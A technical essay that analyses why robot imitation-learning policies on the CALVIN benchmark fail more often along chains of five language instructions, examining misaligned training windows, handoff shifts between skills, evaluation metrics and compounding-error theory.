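# Why success falls along chains of robot instructions: misaligned training windows and skill handoffs

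## The five-instruction test and the two suspected causes of its decay

Language-conditioned robot policies are learned programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Many can follow a single instruction but fail when given several in a row. Across a large set of instruction chains, fewer are still successful after each further step. There are two suspected causes. The training clips for each skill may start or stop at the wrong moments, and the previous skill may leave the robot and the objects in a situation that the next skill's training never covered.

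Much of the evidence comes from one simulated desk, introduced in *CALVIN* (Composing Actions from Language and Vision; Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2022). The desk has a drawer, a sliding door, a button for a green light, a switch for a light bulb, and one red, one blue and one pink block. The robot is an arm with a two-fingered gripper. In one chain of instructions, it has to open the drawer, push a block into it, pick the block out again, stack it on another block, and close the drawer.

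The arm starts in a neutral pose. The policy receives the first instruction, say "go open the drawer", with an image from a fixed camera and, in many versions, a second image from a camera on the gripper and readings of the arm's position. Thirty times a second it issues a command that moves the hand, turns it, and opens or closes the fingers. The hand moves to the handle and pulls. Once the drawer has come out by at least 10 cm, the simulator reports success and the policy receives the next instruction, which is to push the block. The arm does not return to its neutral pose first, so the fingers may still be around the handle.

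The block then has to go from the table top into the drawer. For the third instruction, the gripper must grasp the block and lift it at least 5 cm from the table, and it must not be touching the block when the instruction begins. Under that rule as printed, the third instruction would fail before the arm moved if the gripper were still resting against the block after the push. The fourth instruction begins with the block in the gripper, and the fifth begins with the gripper just above a newly made stack and the drawer still open. Each instruction, with its own success test, is called a subtask, and the moment between consecutive subtasks is called a handoff.

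### Play, and sentences added afterwards

Policies of this kind usually learn by imitation. A person steers the robot remotely while a computer records the observations $s_t$ and the actions $a_t$. Training then adjusts a neural network $\pi_\theta$ so that it gives high probability to what the person did. For a recorded stretch with an instruction $l$ attached, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, l).$$

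Every action in the stretch counts as a correct response to the sentence. The formula has no term for whether it was one.

Demonstrations of one prescribed task at a time take a lot of work to collect, so play data is recorded without assigning tasks. For CALVIN, three untrained people with a virtual-reality headset recorded about 24 hours of play at the desk, roughly six hours in each of four versions of it. They could do whatever they liked, and their only guideline was to explore without dropping objects off the table. The recordings contain many odd starts, retries and half-finished movements, and they don't mark where one action ends and the next begins.

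Researchers can turn such a recording into training examples without any human labour if the goals are pictures. They cut out a short window, use its last image as the goal, and treat the preceding actions as a demonstration of how to get there. If the goals are sentences, people have to write them. Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, therefore drew random windows of one to two seconds from about seven hours of play. They showed these to people as looping clips, beside the first and last frames, and asked, "How do I go from start to finish?" Each answer is a hindsight label, an instruction written after the behaviour it describes.

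Lynch and Sermanet collected 10,000 such pairs, compared with about ten million windows with image goals. They trained their policy on both kinds at once. One encoder for images and another for sentences fed a shared representation of the goal, so the policy could learn most of its motor control from unlabelled play. At test time it received only sentences as goals. The labels were untidy. One was "slightly pull the drawer and then reach for its handle", and another was "do nothing." Lynch and Sermanet noted that several things can happen within one clip and asked their annotators to describe only the main actions, so a sentence may leave out some of the movement in its window.

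Mees and colleagues replaced the human annotator with a program. It draws a window of 64 frames, a little over two seconds, sets the simulator to the first and last frames, and compares the two states. If one of 34 defined tasks was completed in between, at a suitable point in the window, the program attaches one of about eleven stock sentences for that task, making the 64 frames an annotated window. As in the earlier work, only about 1% of the recorded play receives language. The program cannot mistake a push for a lift, as an inattentive annotator might, but it compares only states of the scene, not how the hand moves between them.

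### Running a chain and scoring it

The 34 tasks cover turning, pushing and lifting blocks, putting them away, stacking and unstacking them, and working the drawer, the door and the lights. Mees and colleagues assembled 1,000 chains of five from these tasks, excluding sequences that could not be carried out, cyclic ones (door right, door left, door right) and near-repetitions. The test sentences do not occur in the training set. The name of each CALVIN setting lists the training scenes, then the test scene. D→D uses one version of the desk throughout, ABCD→D trains on all four, and ABC→D tests on a desk whose textures and fittings were not in the training data.

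Before each chain, the evaluator puts the robot in its neutral pose, because a hand already near the drawer would hint at the task. This prevents such hints only for the first instruction. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) describes the rest of the procedure most clearly. Each later instruction starts with the robot and scene as the previous one left them, and the simulator judges success on every instruction by comparing the scene with its state when that instruction began. The policy has 360 steps per instruction, or twelve seconds at thirty commands a second. The evaluator clears the policy's internal memory whenever the instruction changes, and the first failure ends the chain.

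CALVIN also has a single-task test, which involves no handoff between skills. The evaluator resets the simulator to the first state of a recorded human demonstration that the policy has not seen. A policy can do well from such states and still fail from the ones it produces itself.

Published scores were not all measured under the same conditions. Pakdamansavoji notes that three of the ten policies in that comparison had earlier been reported with limits longer than 360 steps. Pakdamansavoji also notes that the output of CALVIN's chain generator depends on how the computer schedules its processes, so two laboratories share the same 1,000 chains only if they store the list. Mees, Hermann and colleagues record corrections to the language labels for ABC and ABCD, and changes to the success criteria for pushing and lifting, in the README of CALVIN's code repository. They mention a memory reset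 only at the start of each evaluation sequence, whereas Pakdamansavoji describes one at every instruction.

Three measures summarise the outcome. The table applies them to 100 invented chains.

| Subtask k | Chains that reached it | Chains that completed it | Chain success at k | Conditional success at k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 60% | 75% |
| 3 | 60 | 48 | 48% | 80% |
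| 4 | 48 | 36 | 36% | 75% |
| 5 | 36 | 18 | 18% | 50% |

Chain success at k is the share of all chains in which at least the first k subtasks succeed. *MAST-VLA* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports it as Success@k, and most CALVIN tables print this column. Conditional success at k is the share of chains reaching subtask k that complete it, which equals chain success at k divided by chain success at k−1. Chain success drops by 20 points between the first and second subtasks and by 18 between the fourth and fifth, but the fifth subtask is much riskier than the second for a chain that reaches it.

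Average length, which ranges from 0 to 5, is the mean number of subtasks completed before the first failure. It equals the sum of the five chain success rates, because a chain that completes three subtasks adds one to each of the first three counts (*What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?*, 2026). Here the sum is 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.48 + 0.36 + 0.18 = 2.42.

*RoboSeed* (2026) evaluated a policy built on the model Qwen3.5-4B in the ABCD→D setting. Of 1,000 chains, 889 got through the first subtask, 798 through the second, 721 through the third, 646 through the fourth and 571 through all five, for an average length of 3.625. The success rate fell by nearly 32 percentage points between the first subtask and the last. But conditional success, the share of chains reaching a subtask that also completed it, was nearly constant at 88.9, 89.8, 90.4, 89.6 and 88.4%. A policy with an independent 90%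 chance of success at each subtask would finish 59% of its chains.

So a steep fall in chain success does not by itself show that later subtasks are harder for the policy. A suspected cause could act in either of two ways, by lowering success at every position or by lowering it more at later ones. (A flat series is weak evidence against the second, since the chains that get far may also be the easier ones.)

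### What might go wrong between one subtask and the next

Suppose a person at play nudges the red block aside and then opens the drawer, and the window labelled "open the drawer" includes the end of the nudge. Imitation training then teaches the policy to nudge a block as part of its response to that instruction. If the window ends too late, the policy learns to start on something else once the drawer is open, and if it ends too early, the policy learns to reach without pulling. Segmentation noise is any such mismatch in timing between a window and the behaviour its label describes. Cutting the data further into training windows adds to the risk, since those used for CALVIN's baseline policy are only 16 to 32 frames long.

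It is less obvious why badly cut windows would make success decay along the chain, and not just produce a mediocre policy. A blurred notion of "open the drawer" should do as much harm when the instruction comes first as when it comes fifth. It would lower every conditional success rate, so the product of those rates would fall faster. To hurt later subtasks more, badly cut windows would have to damage something the first subtask hardly needs, such as letting go of one object and crossing the desk to another. The damage would also be limited in a scheme like Lynch and Sermanet's, where the great majority of windows have an image goal and so end at their goal by construction.

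Handoff shift, the other suspected cause, is the difference between the states in which a subtask starts during a chain and those in which it started in training. A human player who opens a drawer will probably finish the pull and move the hand away before doing something else, but the simulator changes the instruction as soon as the drawer passes 10 cm. The next subtask then begins with the arm in a posture that may be rare in the recordings and the objects in an arrangement that may be rarer still. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes this as earlier errors carrying over to later instructions, since nobody resets the scene. Because the chain stops at the first failure, only errors within successful subtasks can carry over. For example, a block may have landed in a corner of the drawer, or the drawer may have opened barely 10 cm, which leaves no slack for a closing subtask that requires 10 cm of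 travel.

Mees and colleagues noticed early on that their baseline's performance depended heavily on the robot's initial position. They suspected that the policy was relying on context instead of separating the starting state from the task. Such a policy would perform poorly at a handoff, where the arm's position depends on the previous instruction. However, their observation was qualitative and did not measure how much handoffs reduce success.

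The decay could also have other causes. Some tasks are harder than others, and they are not spread evenly along the chain. For example, placing a held block can never come first, because the gripper starts empty. In ABC→D, the unfamiliar desk may lower success at every position. Mees and colleagues also saw their baseline make the right movement on the wrong block, choosing red instead of blue, and traced this to a language model that represents the two sentences almost identically. Neither better-aligned training windows nor smoother handoffs would obviously fix that. The evaluator also clears the policy's memory at each new instruction, so a policy that uses past frames loses what it had learned about the scene, including information about anything now hidden from the cameras.

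The two main suspected causes are also hard to separate, because how a training window is cut determines which starting states the policy learns from. Mees and colleagues deliberately included the hand's movement towards an object in their annotated windows, so that a policy could learn to begin a task from arbitrary positions. A policy trained on windows that start with the fingers already on a drawer handle may open the drawer well from there but fail when the previous skill leaves the hand at the other end of the desk. Both the cut and the starting state would have caused that failure.

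## How training windows are cut from play recordings and where they miss the task

CALVIN's labelling program determines which movements the policy learns to connect with a sentence and which positions it learns to start from. The program draws 64-frame windows at random and compares the first and last frames of each to detect a completed task. As Mees and colleagues explain in an appendix, it also checks that neither that task nor any other was already complete within the first half of the window. The program assigns one of the 389 stock sentences to a window only if it passes.

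This halfway check keeps the hand's approach in the window. Without it, many windows would start with the fingers already on the handle and end long after the pull.

In an invented stretch of play, a person slides the red block 12 cm to the right at a steady speed from frame 970 to frame 1,000. The hand then moves to the drawer, begins to pull at frame 1,030 and has the drawer 10 cm out at frame 1,045. The drawer comes to rest at 12 cm, the hand lets go, and at frame 1,070 it presses the button for the green light. To get the label "open the drawer", a window must have frame 1,045 in its second half. The 32 windows that start at frames 982 to 1,013 meet this condition.

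Eighteen of them start while the block is still sliding. The halfway check does not catch this because it counts a slide as a task only if the block moves more than 10 cm between the two frames compared. From frame 982 onwards, less than 8 cm of the slide remains. Another seven windows start late enough to include the button press, so two tasks are complete by the last frame. The appendix does not specify which sentence such a window gets, or whether the program discards it. The remaining seven windows, which start at frames 1,000 to 1,006, each contain one whole task and no large piece of another.

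Because the program compares only two frames at a time, the check also cannot detect anything the person did and then undid between them, such as switching the light bulb on and off again before the halfway frame.

"Go open the drawer", though, correctly describes a change between the first and last frames of all 32 windows. The errors in these labels are mainly in timing, apart from the faulty annotations in early downloads of ABC and ABCD, which Mees and colleagues later corrected. The instruction describes the full 64 frames but may not describe a shorter segment of them.

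### How much of the play has a label

Mees and colleagues say they annotated 1% of the recorded interaction. If that means 1% of the frames, it is hard to reconcile with the figures they report of about 20,000 language directives and about 2.4 million recorded steps. If each directive belongs to one annotated window of 64 frames, the windows add up to 1.28 million frames, or 53% of the recording.

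The figure makes sense as a share of windows. A 64-frame window can start at almost any frame of the recording, so there are about 2.4 million possible windows, and 20,000 of them is 0.8%. The paper's count of about 40 million short windows for image goals seems to be calculated the same way, since 2.4 million starting frames times the 17 possible lengths from 16 to 32 frames is 40.8 million.

The true share of frames with a label is far more than 1% but probably below 53%, because windows drawn at random can overlap, and the ones that pass the checks cluster around the same completed tasks. Overlap also means that the same movement can appear under two instructions. In the invented example, the hand leaves the drawer and heads for the button after frame 1,048. In a window labelled "open the drawer", those frames come after the task is done. In a window labelled "push the button", they are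 the approach. Imitation training treats the movement as a correct response to both instructions.

### From 64 frames to a training example

In Lynch and Sermanet's data, each sentence is paired with the same stretch of play that the annotator watched. CALVIN's baseline makes a second cut to get training windows of 16 to 32 frames, and pads the shorter ones to 32. HULC (Hierarchical Universal Language Conditioned Policies), a later policy from the same group, uses windows of 20 to 32 frames (Mees, Hermann and Burgard, 2022, *What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*).

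Neither paper explains where in the 64 frames the shorter window goes. Lukas Hermann, one of CALVIN's authors, addressed this on the benchmark's GitHub page when a user asked about the fixed clip length in the thread *Data storage format* (COST-97, 2024). The training window slides over the whole recording for image goals, but only within the 64 labeled frames for sentences. Hermann added that most tasks take less than 64 frames, so some frames at the beginning or end usually do not strictly belong to the task. He also acknowledged that a 16-frame crop may not show the task being completed, "but this is not a problem."

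A good argument for his view is that the imitation objective scores each action separately, given the current observation and the sentence. Moving towards the handle is the right response to "open the drawer" even if the window ends before the pull, and other crops of the same 64 frames will include the pull. Over many training steps, the policy is trained on every part of the movement with the right sentence attached.

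The argument is weaker for the parts of the network that treat a window as a whole. Both the CALVIN baseline and HULC use a latent plan, a short code into which one network compresses the entire window during training. The policy uses this code to choose its actions. There is no recorded window at test time, so a second network learns to predict the code from the first frame and the instruction alone. If a window for opening a drawer ends before the pull, its code represents only the reach, and the second network learns to predict a reach as the whole plan for opening the drawer from that position.

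HULC also has a language-alignment loss, which moves the network's representation of a video window closer to that of its own sentence and further from those of the other sentences in the same training batch. A 20-frame clip of a hand crossing the desk could be the start of opening the drawer or of flipping the switch, but the loss would still push it towards one sentence and away from the other. Mees and colleagues write that the meaning of an instruction becomes apparent only after the robot has acted for several time steps, so they compare the sentence with a representation of the whole sequence rather than a single image. An obvious further step would be to restrict the loss to windows near the end of the 64 frames. The paper does not mention such a restriction, although an implementation could include one.

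### Where a training window can miss the task

One of the seven clean annotated windows runs from frame 1,000 to frame 1,063. A 16-frame training window can start at any of the annotated window's first 49 frames.

Fifteen of these windows end before the fingers begin to pull at frame 1,030, so they contain only the approach. The policy learns a useful movement from them, but nothing in them distinguishes opening the drawer from any other task that requires moving in that direction. One of CALVIN's stock sentences is "grasp the handle of the drawer and open it", but in these clips the hand neither grasps the handle nor opens the drawer.

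In another fifteen, the pull has begun but the window ends before the drawer is 10 cm out, so the completion is cut off. This is harmless for the action at each frame, since pulling is correct up to the last frame shown.

Sixteen windows include frame 1,045, when the drawer reaches 10 cm. All but one continue past it, by up to 15 frames, as the hand releases the handle and moves towards the button. Three more start after the drawer is open, so they consist entirely of trailing frames. They are labelled "open the drawer" but show the hand leaving the drawer.

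Two tasks can also end up in one training window. An annotated window from frame 1,013 to frame 1,076 contains both the pull and the button press. Seven of the 33 possible 32-frame windows inside it include both completions. A 16-frame window cannot include both, because the completions are 25 frames apart. Shorter windows mix tasks less often, but they also miss more completions.

The harm done by trailing frames should depend on the task. The instruction changes once the drawer is 10 cm out, so the policy rarely has to act on "open the drawer" with the drawer already open, and may never use what it learned from those frames. For pushing a block, however, the success test measures how far the block has moved since the instruction began, and a camera image does not show where it started. A block that the person has just finished pushing left can look the same as one that still needs pushing.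 If the trailing frames show the hand leaving the block, the policy learns to move away from a block it has yet to push. Turning a block raises the same problem. This is inferred from the success criteria, not shown by an experiment, but it suggests that an average over all 34 tasks could hide much of the effect of badly placed window ends.

The first frames of a window can also fail to match the instruction. In the annotated window that starts at frame 982, the first 19 frames show the end of the block slide. The drawer is closed and the instruction is to open it, but the recorded action is to keep pushing the block. Unlike an open drawer with an instruction to open it, this situation occurs in a chain whenever a drawer instruction follows a block instruction.

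### How often the completion falls inside

The example can be generalised with two assumptions. The first is that the completion is equally likely to fall on each frame from 33 to 64 of the annotated window. The second is that a training window of $w$ frames is equally likely to start at each of the $65-w$ places where it fits. The chance that it includes the completion is then

$$P(\text{completion included}) = \frac{w}{64}.$$

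A window of $w$ frames covers $w$ of the 64 positions, so a position's average chance of being covered is $w/64$. Evenly placed windows cover the two halves of the 64 frames symmetrically, so the average for the second half is also $w/64$. Half of all 32-frame windows therefore include the completion, as do a quarter of all 16-frame windows.

| Length of training window | Ends before the completion | Includes the completion | Starts after the completion |
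|---|---|---|---|
| 16 frames | 66.3% | 25.0% | 8.7% |
| 20 frames | 63.3% | 31.3% | 5.4% |
| 24 frames | 59.8% | 37.5% | 2.7% |
| 32 frames | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |

If the program draws every length from 16 to 32 equally often and then chooses where to place the window, 37.5% of the baseline's windows include the task's completion. HULC's longer minimum length raises this to 40.6%. Hermann's description of a sliding window could also describe a program that picks the starting frame first and then a length that fits. In that case, windows near the end are shorter, and the figures rise to about 40% and 44%. Either way, most language-labelled training windows do not show the task being completed.

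The first assumption holds in the drawer example because an open drawer stays open, so each of the 32 windows puts the completion at a different position from 33 to 64. A lift, though, counts only if the block is still in the air in the last frame. If the person holds the block above the 5 cm mark for just ten frames, only windows with the completion in their last ten frames can get the label. The chance of including the completion then falls to 17% for a 32-frame window and 11% for a 16-frame one. A person who lifts a block to carry it somewhere will usually hold it for longer, but the general figures are probably still too high for tasks whose result is brief. Other tasks nearby also shift the distribution, because the halfway check removes some of the possible windows.

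A window that misses the completion can still contain the right actions for the instruction. Under the same two assumptions, frames after the completion make up 19% of all frames in 16-frame windows and 16% in 32-frame windows. So for a policy that learns each action separately, at least four fifths of the labelled frames come at or before the completion. Some of those will show the end of an earlier activity, but we can't tell how many from the rule because that depends on how people play. For a latent plan or an alignment loss, the share of windows without a completion matters more than these shares of frames.

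### A set trimmed by hand

In *Exploring and Improving the Spatial Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Sharma (2023) trimmed CALVIN clips to the action named in the label, though to test chatbots rather than to train a robot. The chatbots had to name a movement from a list of the gripper's positions in space. The test used 30 clips, each showing a lift, a slide or a rotation. Many contained so much other movement that they did not resemble the action in their label, so Sharma had a person extract the matching part, for example only the lifting portion of a lift, and called the result CALVIN-Cleaned. The rotation clips stayed as they were because the back-and-forth movement that identifies a rotation ran through the whole clip.

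With no examples in the prompt, ChatGPT-4 named 27% of the original clips correctly and 47% of the trimmed ones. With a simpler spatial question as a warm-up, its accuracy rose from 60% on the original clips to 80% on the trimmed ones. ChatGPT-3.5 gained little or nothing from the trimming, and with worked reasoning in the prompt its accuracy fell from 36% to 26%. The smaller differences mean little because, in a set of 30 clips, a single clip changes accuracy by more than three percentage points.

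The gains for ChatGPT-4 fit the idea that an annotated window contains a good deal of movement its label does not describe. But a language model reading coordinates cannot see the drawer or the block and has to name the whole movement at once, while a robot policy sees the scene and has to choose only the next action. The human editor also removed some movement that belongs in the window when the goal is to train a policy. Some of the "extraneous" movement in a lift clip must be the hand's approach to the block, which Mees and colleagues deliberately included.

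### Which starting states the windows provide

The program draws its windows at random, so a window can start anywhere in human play as long as the arm completes the task in the window's second half. At the start, the arm may be hovering, crossing the desk or finishing something else. The second cut adds more starting points, because each 16-frame training window begins at one of 49 frames within the 64-frame annotated window. From a single annotated window, one training window can start with the arm at the far side of the desk, another with it halfway to the handle and a third with the pull under way.

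The success criteria restrict these starts for some tasks. Mees and colleagues apply the no-contact rule to taking a block off a stack as well as to lifts. If the task is to place a block in the drawer or the sliding cabinet, the gripper must already be holding the block in the air. If the task is to push a block into the drawer, the block must start on the table. These conditions apply to the first of the 64 frames, but a training window can start later, so a window cropped from a lift can still begin with the fingers around the block.

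Mees and colleagues point out that tasks that depend on an earlier one are also rarer in play. Nobody can unstack blocks before someone has stacked them. Because these tasks need a particular starting situation, the policy has fewer chances to learn them.

The training data includes windows that start just after another task, but the labelling rule makes some of them scarce. In the invented example, the button press at frame 1,070 comes only 25 frames after the drawer opens. If no other task were nearby, 32 windows would qualify for the label "push the button", but most of them fail the halfway check because the drawer opens completely in their first half. Another seven contain both completions in their second half. Only five, starting at frames 1,034 to 1,038, have the button press as their single task. They pass because the drawer is already more than 2 cm out when they begin, which leaves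 less than the 10 cm of movement that counts as opening it.

Those five windows are valuable because a training window inside them can start as a handoff does in a CALVIN chain: at frame 1,045, with the fingers still on the handle, the drawer 10 cm out and the instruction to press the button. A player who pauses longer between tasks leaves more windows of this kind than one who goes straight from task to task, even though the second player's recording is full of transitions.

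An annotated window also can't start more than 63 frames, a little over two seconds, before the completion, while the evaluator gives the policy twelve seconds per instruction. If a person takes three seconds to cross the desk and open the drawer, the first second never appears in a window labelled "open the drawer". The policy has to learn that part of the movement from windows with image goals or from other tasks.

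The first subtask of a chain has no obvious advantage in this respect. It starts from the neutral pose, but play recordings run for as long as five or ten minutes without a reset, according to Hermann in the thread COST-97 opened. Few labelled windows will start from that pose unless people often returned the arm to it while playing. A fall in success after the first subtask therefore can't be explained simply by the arm leaving a familiar starting position.

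Tighter cutting therefore has both a benefit and a drawback. If an editor trims every drawer clip to the pull itself, frames 1,030 to 1,045 in the example, the clip matches its sentence almost perfectly, but every remaining start has the fingers already at the handle. Starting the clip at frame 1,000 instead would remove the end of the slide and keep the whole approach.

The two ends of a window therefore need different treatment. Cutting everything after frame 1,045 removes no start that a chain would use for this instruction, because the drawer is already open in all those frames. Cutting the beginning removes both misleading actions and useful starts, and it removes more useful starts the closer the cut comes to the pull. If an experiment tightens both ends at once, the two effects could cancel and leave success unchanged.

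Training windows can contain only what people did at the desk. A policy may open the drawer with the wrist twisted or a finger caught behind the handle and still pass the 10 cm test. If no player ever left the arm in that position, no choice of window will add it to the training data.

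## How errors multiply along a chain: the theory

Robot researchers often say that errors compound along a chain, which can mean three things. The first is that even with a constant failure rate, fewer chains are still intact after each subtask, because a chain needs all its subtasks to succeed. The second is that the failure rate rises, so later subtasks are more likely to fail than earlier ones. The third is drift within a single subtask. A small error puts the hand slightly off its path, the next movement starts from there, and the gap may grow until the fingers miss the handle they were reaching for.

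### A constant failure rate

Chain success at k is the product of the conditional success rates up to that point. If $c_j$ is conditional success on subtask $j$, then

$$S_k = c_1 \times c_2 \times \cdots \times c_k.$$

This is true by definition, however much one subtask affects the next. If every rate equals the same number $p$, the product becomes $p^k$.

| Conditional success at every subtask | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
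|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% | 77% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% | 59% |

Suppose the lower row shows the same policy after retraining on badly cut windows, which lowered its success rate by five points on every subtask. The gap between the rows grows from 5 points after one subtask to 18 after five, and average length falls from 4.30 to 3.69. Noise that lowers success equally at every position can therefore produce, on its own, the kind of decay people tend to blame on handoffs.

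*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the number of steps. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and one mistake ruins the task, the success rate falls to $s$ after about $\ln s / \ln p$ steps. Half of all chains would survive 13.5 subtasks at a 95% success rate per subtask and 6.6 at 90%, so doubling the failure rate roughly halves the chain length a policy can manage.

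### A failure rate that rises

Sinha and colleagues also found a case where the rate does not stay constant. They gave language models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. At each turn, the model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Accuracy on individual turns then declined, and within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

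The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the model's own earlier mistakes remaining in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, and set the share that were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length caused part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, except in models that reason before answering.

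A robot's equivalent of that record is the scene that earlier subtasks leave at a handoff. An experimenter can measure the scene's effect by changing it while keeping the policy fixed, which is much easier than inferring the effect from a success curve.

The success curve is a poor guide to how the failure rate changes along a chain, because chains differ in difficulty. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, modelled AI agents' failures on long software tasks with a constant rate, but noted in a footnote that averaging over easy and hard tasks can make a constant rate look like a falling one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves the stronger result that when tasks differ in difficulty, constant, rising and falling rates within a task can all produce the same success curve. Repeated runs of each task help to distinguish these cases,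 but only under further assumptions about how the runs and tasks are related. In a simulator, it is easy to repeat runs and also possible to restart from a saved scene.

### What imitation theory says about drift

The standard analysis of imitation compares a learned policy with the expert it copies, over an episode of $T$ steps. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the policy's extra cost over the episode is at most $T^2\varepsilon$, if the cost of each step is between 0 and 1. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result and notes that the extra cost does grow quadratically with $T$ in some problems.

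*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation. The probability that the first error comes at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If the policy never recovers, it fails on all $T-t+1$ steps from $t$ onward. Summing over all $t$ gives an expected loss of at most about $T^2\varepsilon$, and never more than $T$.

For example, take a policy that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erring at each step and never recovers from an error. It loses an average of 1.8 steps in a subtask of 60 steps, or two seconds, and 41 steps in a 300-step episode of five such subtasks. If someone restored a familiar arrangement before each subtask, it would lose only 9 steps in total.

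The chance of a first error is the same at every step, and the square comes from counting everything after that error as lost. CALVIN scores subtasks the same way. At a small constant failure rate $q$, a chain of five falls short of full length by about $15q$ subtasks on average, whereas five separate trials would produce only $5q$ failures.

The bound also does not account for the errors that matter most at a handoff, because $\varepsilon$ measures only how well the policy copies the expert in the expert's own states. A policy that opens the drawer with a finger caught behind the handle has passed the subtask, but $\varepsilon$ does not measure how it will act next. In the worst case it never recovers, though in practice it may free the finger and carry on.

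Ross and colleagues' own method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects training data from such states. The policy runs, the expert gives the correct action for every state the policy reached, and the policy retrains on the old and new data together. These steps then repeat. If the final policy makes errors at rate $\varepsilon$ in the states it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. When an expert could repair any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to the length $T$.

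CALVIN's recordings cannot supply this kind of correction because the players never saw the states that a policy would later produce. Ross and colleagues also describe an earlier method, forward training, which trains a separate policy for each time step on the states that the preceding policies produce. They call it impractical for long episodes, but the same idea could be applied to subtasks by training each skill from the states where the previous skill tends to stop.

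### Does length itself have to hurt?

Quadratic growth is not inevitable even when no expert is available to correct the policy. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study policies trained to give high probability to the recorded actions, which is the same objective as for the play data. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the policy's shortfall in reward is at most

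$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the largest total reward possible in an episode, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The number of steps does not appear. A chain that earns one point for completing all five subtasks, and nothing otherwise, has $R = 1$ however many steps it takes.

The proof uses the probability that policy and expert differ anywhere in an episode. This probability is the same over the policy's episodes as over the expert's, so moving from one set of states to the other adds no penalty. The result requires the expert to be among the candidate policies. All steps must also share one set of network parameters, since otherwise $\log|\Pi|$ grows with the number of steps.

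The theorem assumes that the $n$ demonstrations are complete episodes that start in the same way as the test. A complete demonstration of a CALVIN chain would show a person following five instructions in order, but each labelled window shows only one. At best, the guarantee therefore covers a single subtask started from the states in the windows. It extends to the chain only if every handoff produces such a state. People at play also do different things in the same state, and for such experts the shortfall shrinks more slowly, with $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$.

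Continuous movement creates a separate problem, because a policy that commands distances and angles will almost never output exactly the same number as a person. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that if an action counts as correct only when it matches exactly, a learner can get arbitrarily close to the expert and still have an error rate of 100%. The quadratic bound becomes useless, and so does the guarantee from Foster and colleagues for this kind of expert.

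Simchowitz and colleagues then construct problems in which execution error over $T$ steps grows at least in proportion to $1.05^T$, up to a ceiling, even though the expert is smooth and predictable and the physical system damps disturbances by itself. The result applies to any learner that sees only demonstrations and returns a smooth policy whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. The growth factor is about 19 over 60 steps and more than two million over 300, so the ceiling would limit the error long before the end of a chain.

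Their construction uses two systems that look identical along the expert's path. Off that path, a correction that stabilizes one system destabilizes the other. Because the expert never leaves the path, the learner cannot tell from the data which system it is in. Nobody has shown that this problem arises for a robot working at a desk with a drawer. Foster and colleagues ran an experiment on a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, and found that performance relative to the expert did not worsen as the task got longer.

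In a chain of short subtasks, error growth probably depends on how many steps an error can grow for before something shrinks it. For example, closing the fingers around a handle brings the hand to nearly the same place however it approached. If every subtask includes such a correction, drift in the hand resets to almost zero each time, and the relevant $T$ is closer to 60 than to 300. Errors in object positions may not be corrected this way. A block counts as pushed once it has moved far enough, wherever it ends up, and the next subtask may have to grasp it there.

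The form of the policy and the spread of the data can also prevent errors from growing exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary imitation avoids this growth if the expert reliably corrects disturbances and the demonstrations are spread smoothly enough over the surrounding states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves similar results for two common practices. In action chunking, the policy predicts a sequence of movements and carries them out without new observations. This prevents exponential growth if the arm and its low-level controller damp disturbances on their own, which Zhang and colleagues argue is typical when commands set the position of the hand. In noise injection, the experimenter adds small random disturbances to the expert's movements during recording,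 so the data include the expert's corrections. On a simulated running robot, enough noise did about as well as methods in which an expert repeatedly corrects the policy.

Play data may already have some of this spread, since they include retries and unusual starting positions. But the guarantees for noise injection apply to small departures from the expert's path. A handoff can leave the robot's hand several centimetres from anywhere a person would have begun the task, and adding a little noise around the recorded paths wouldn't cover positions that far away.

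### Segmentation noise as a mixture

The theory so far assumes that the recorded actions are right for the instruction. Badly placed windows break that assumption. For instruction $l$ and state $s$, the actions in the training data follow

$$\pi_{\text{data}}(a \mid s,l) = \bigl(1-\eta(s,l)\bigr)\,\pi_{\text{right}}(a \mid s,l) + \eta(s,l)\,\pi_{\text{other}}(a \mid s).$$

The number $\eta(s,l)$ is the share of examples at state $s$, under instruction $l$, in which the person was doing something else. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020) uses a similar mixture of expert and non-expert behaviour, but with a single share for the whole dataset and more than half of the data from the expert.

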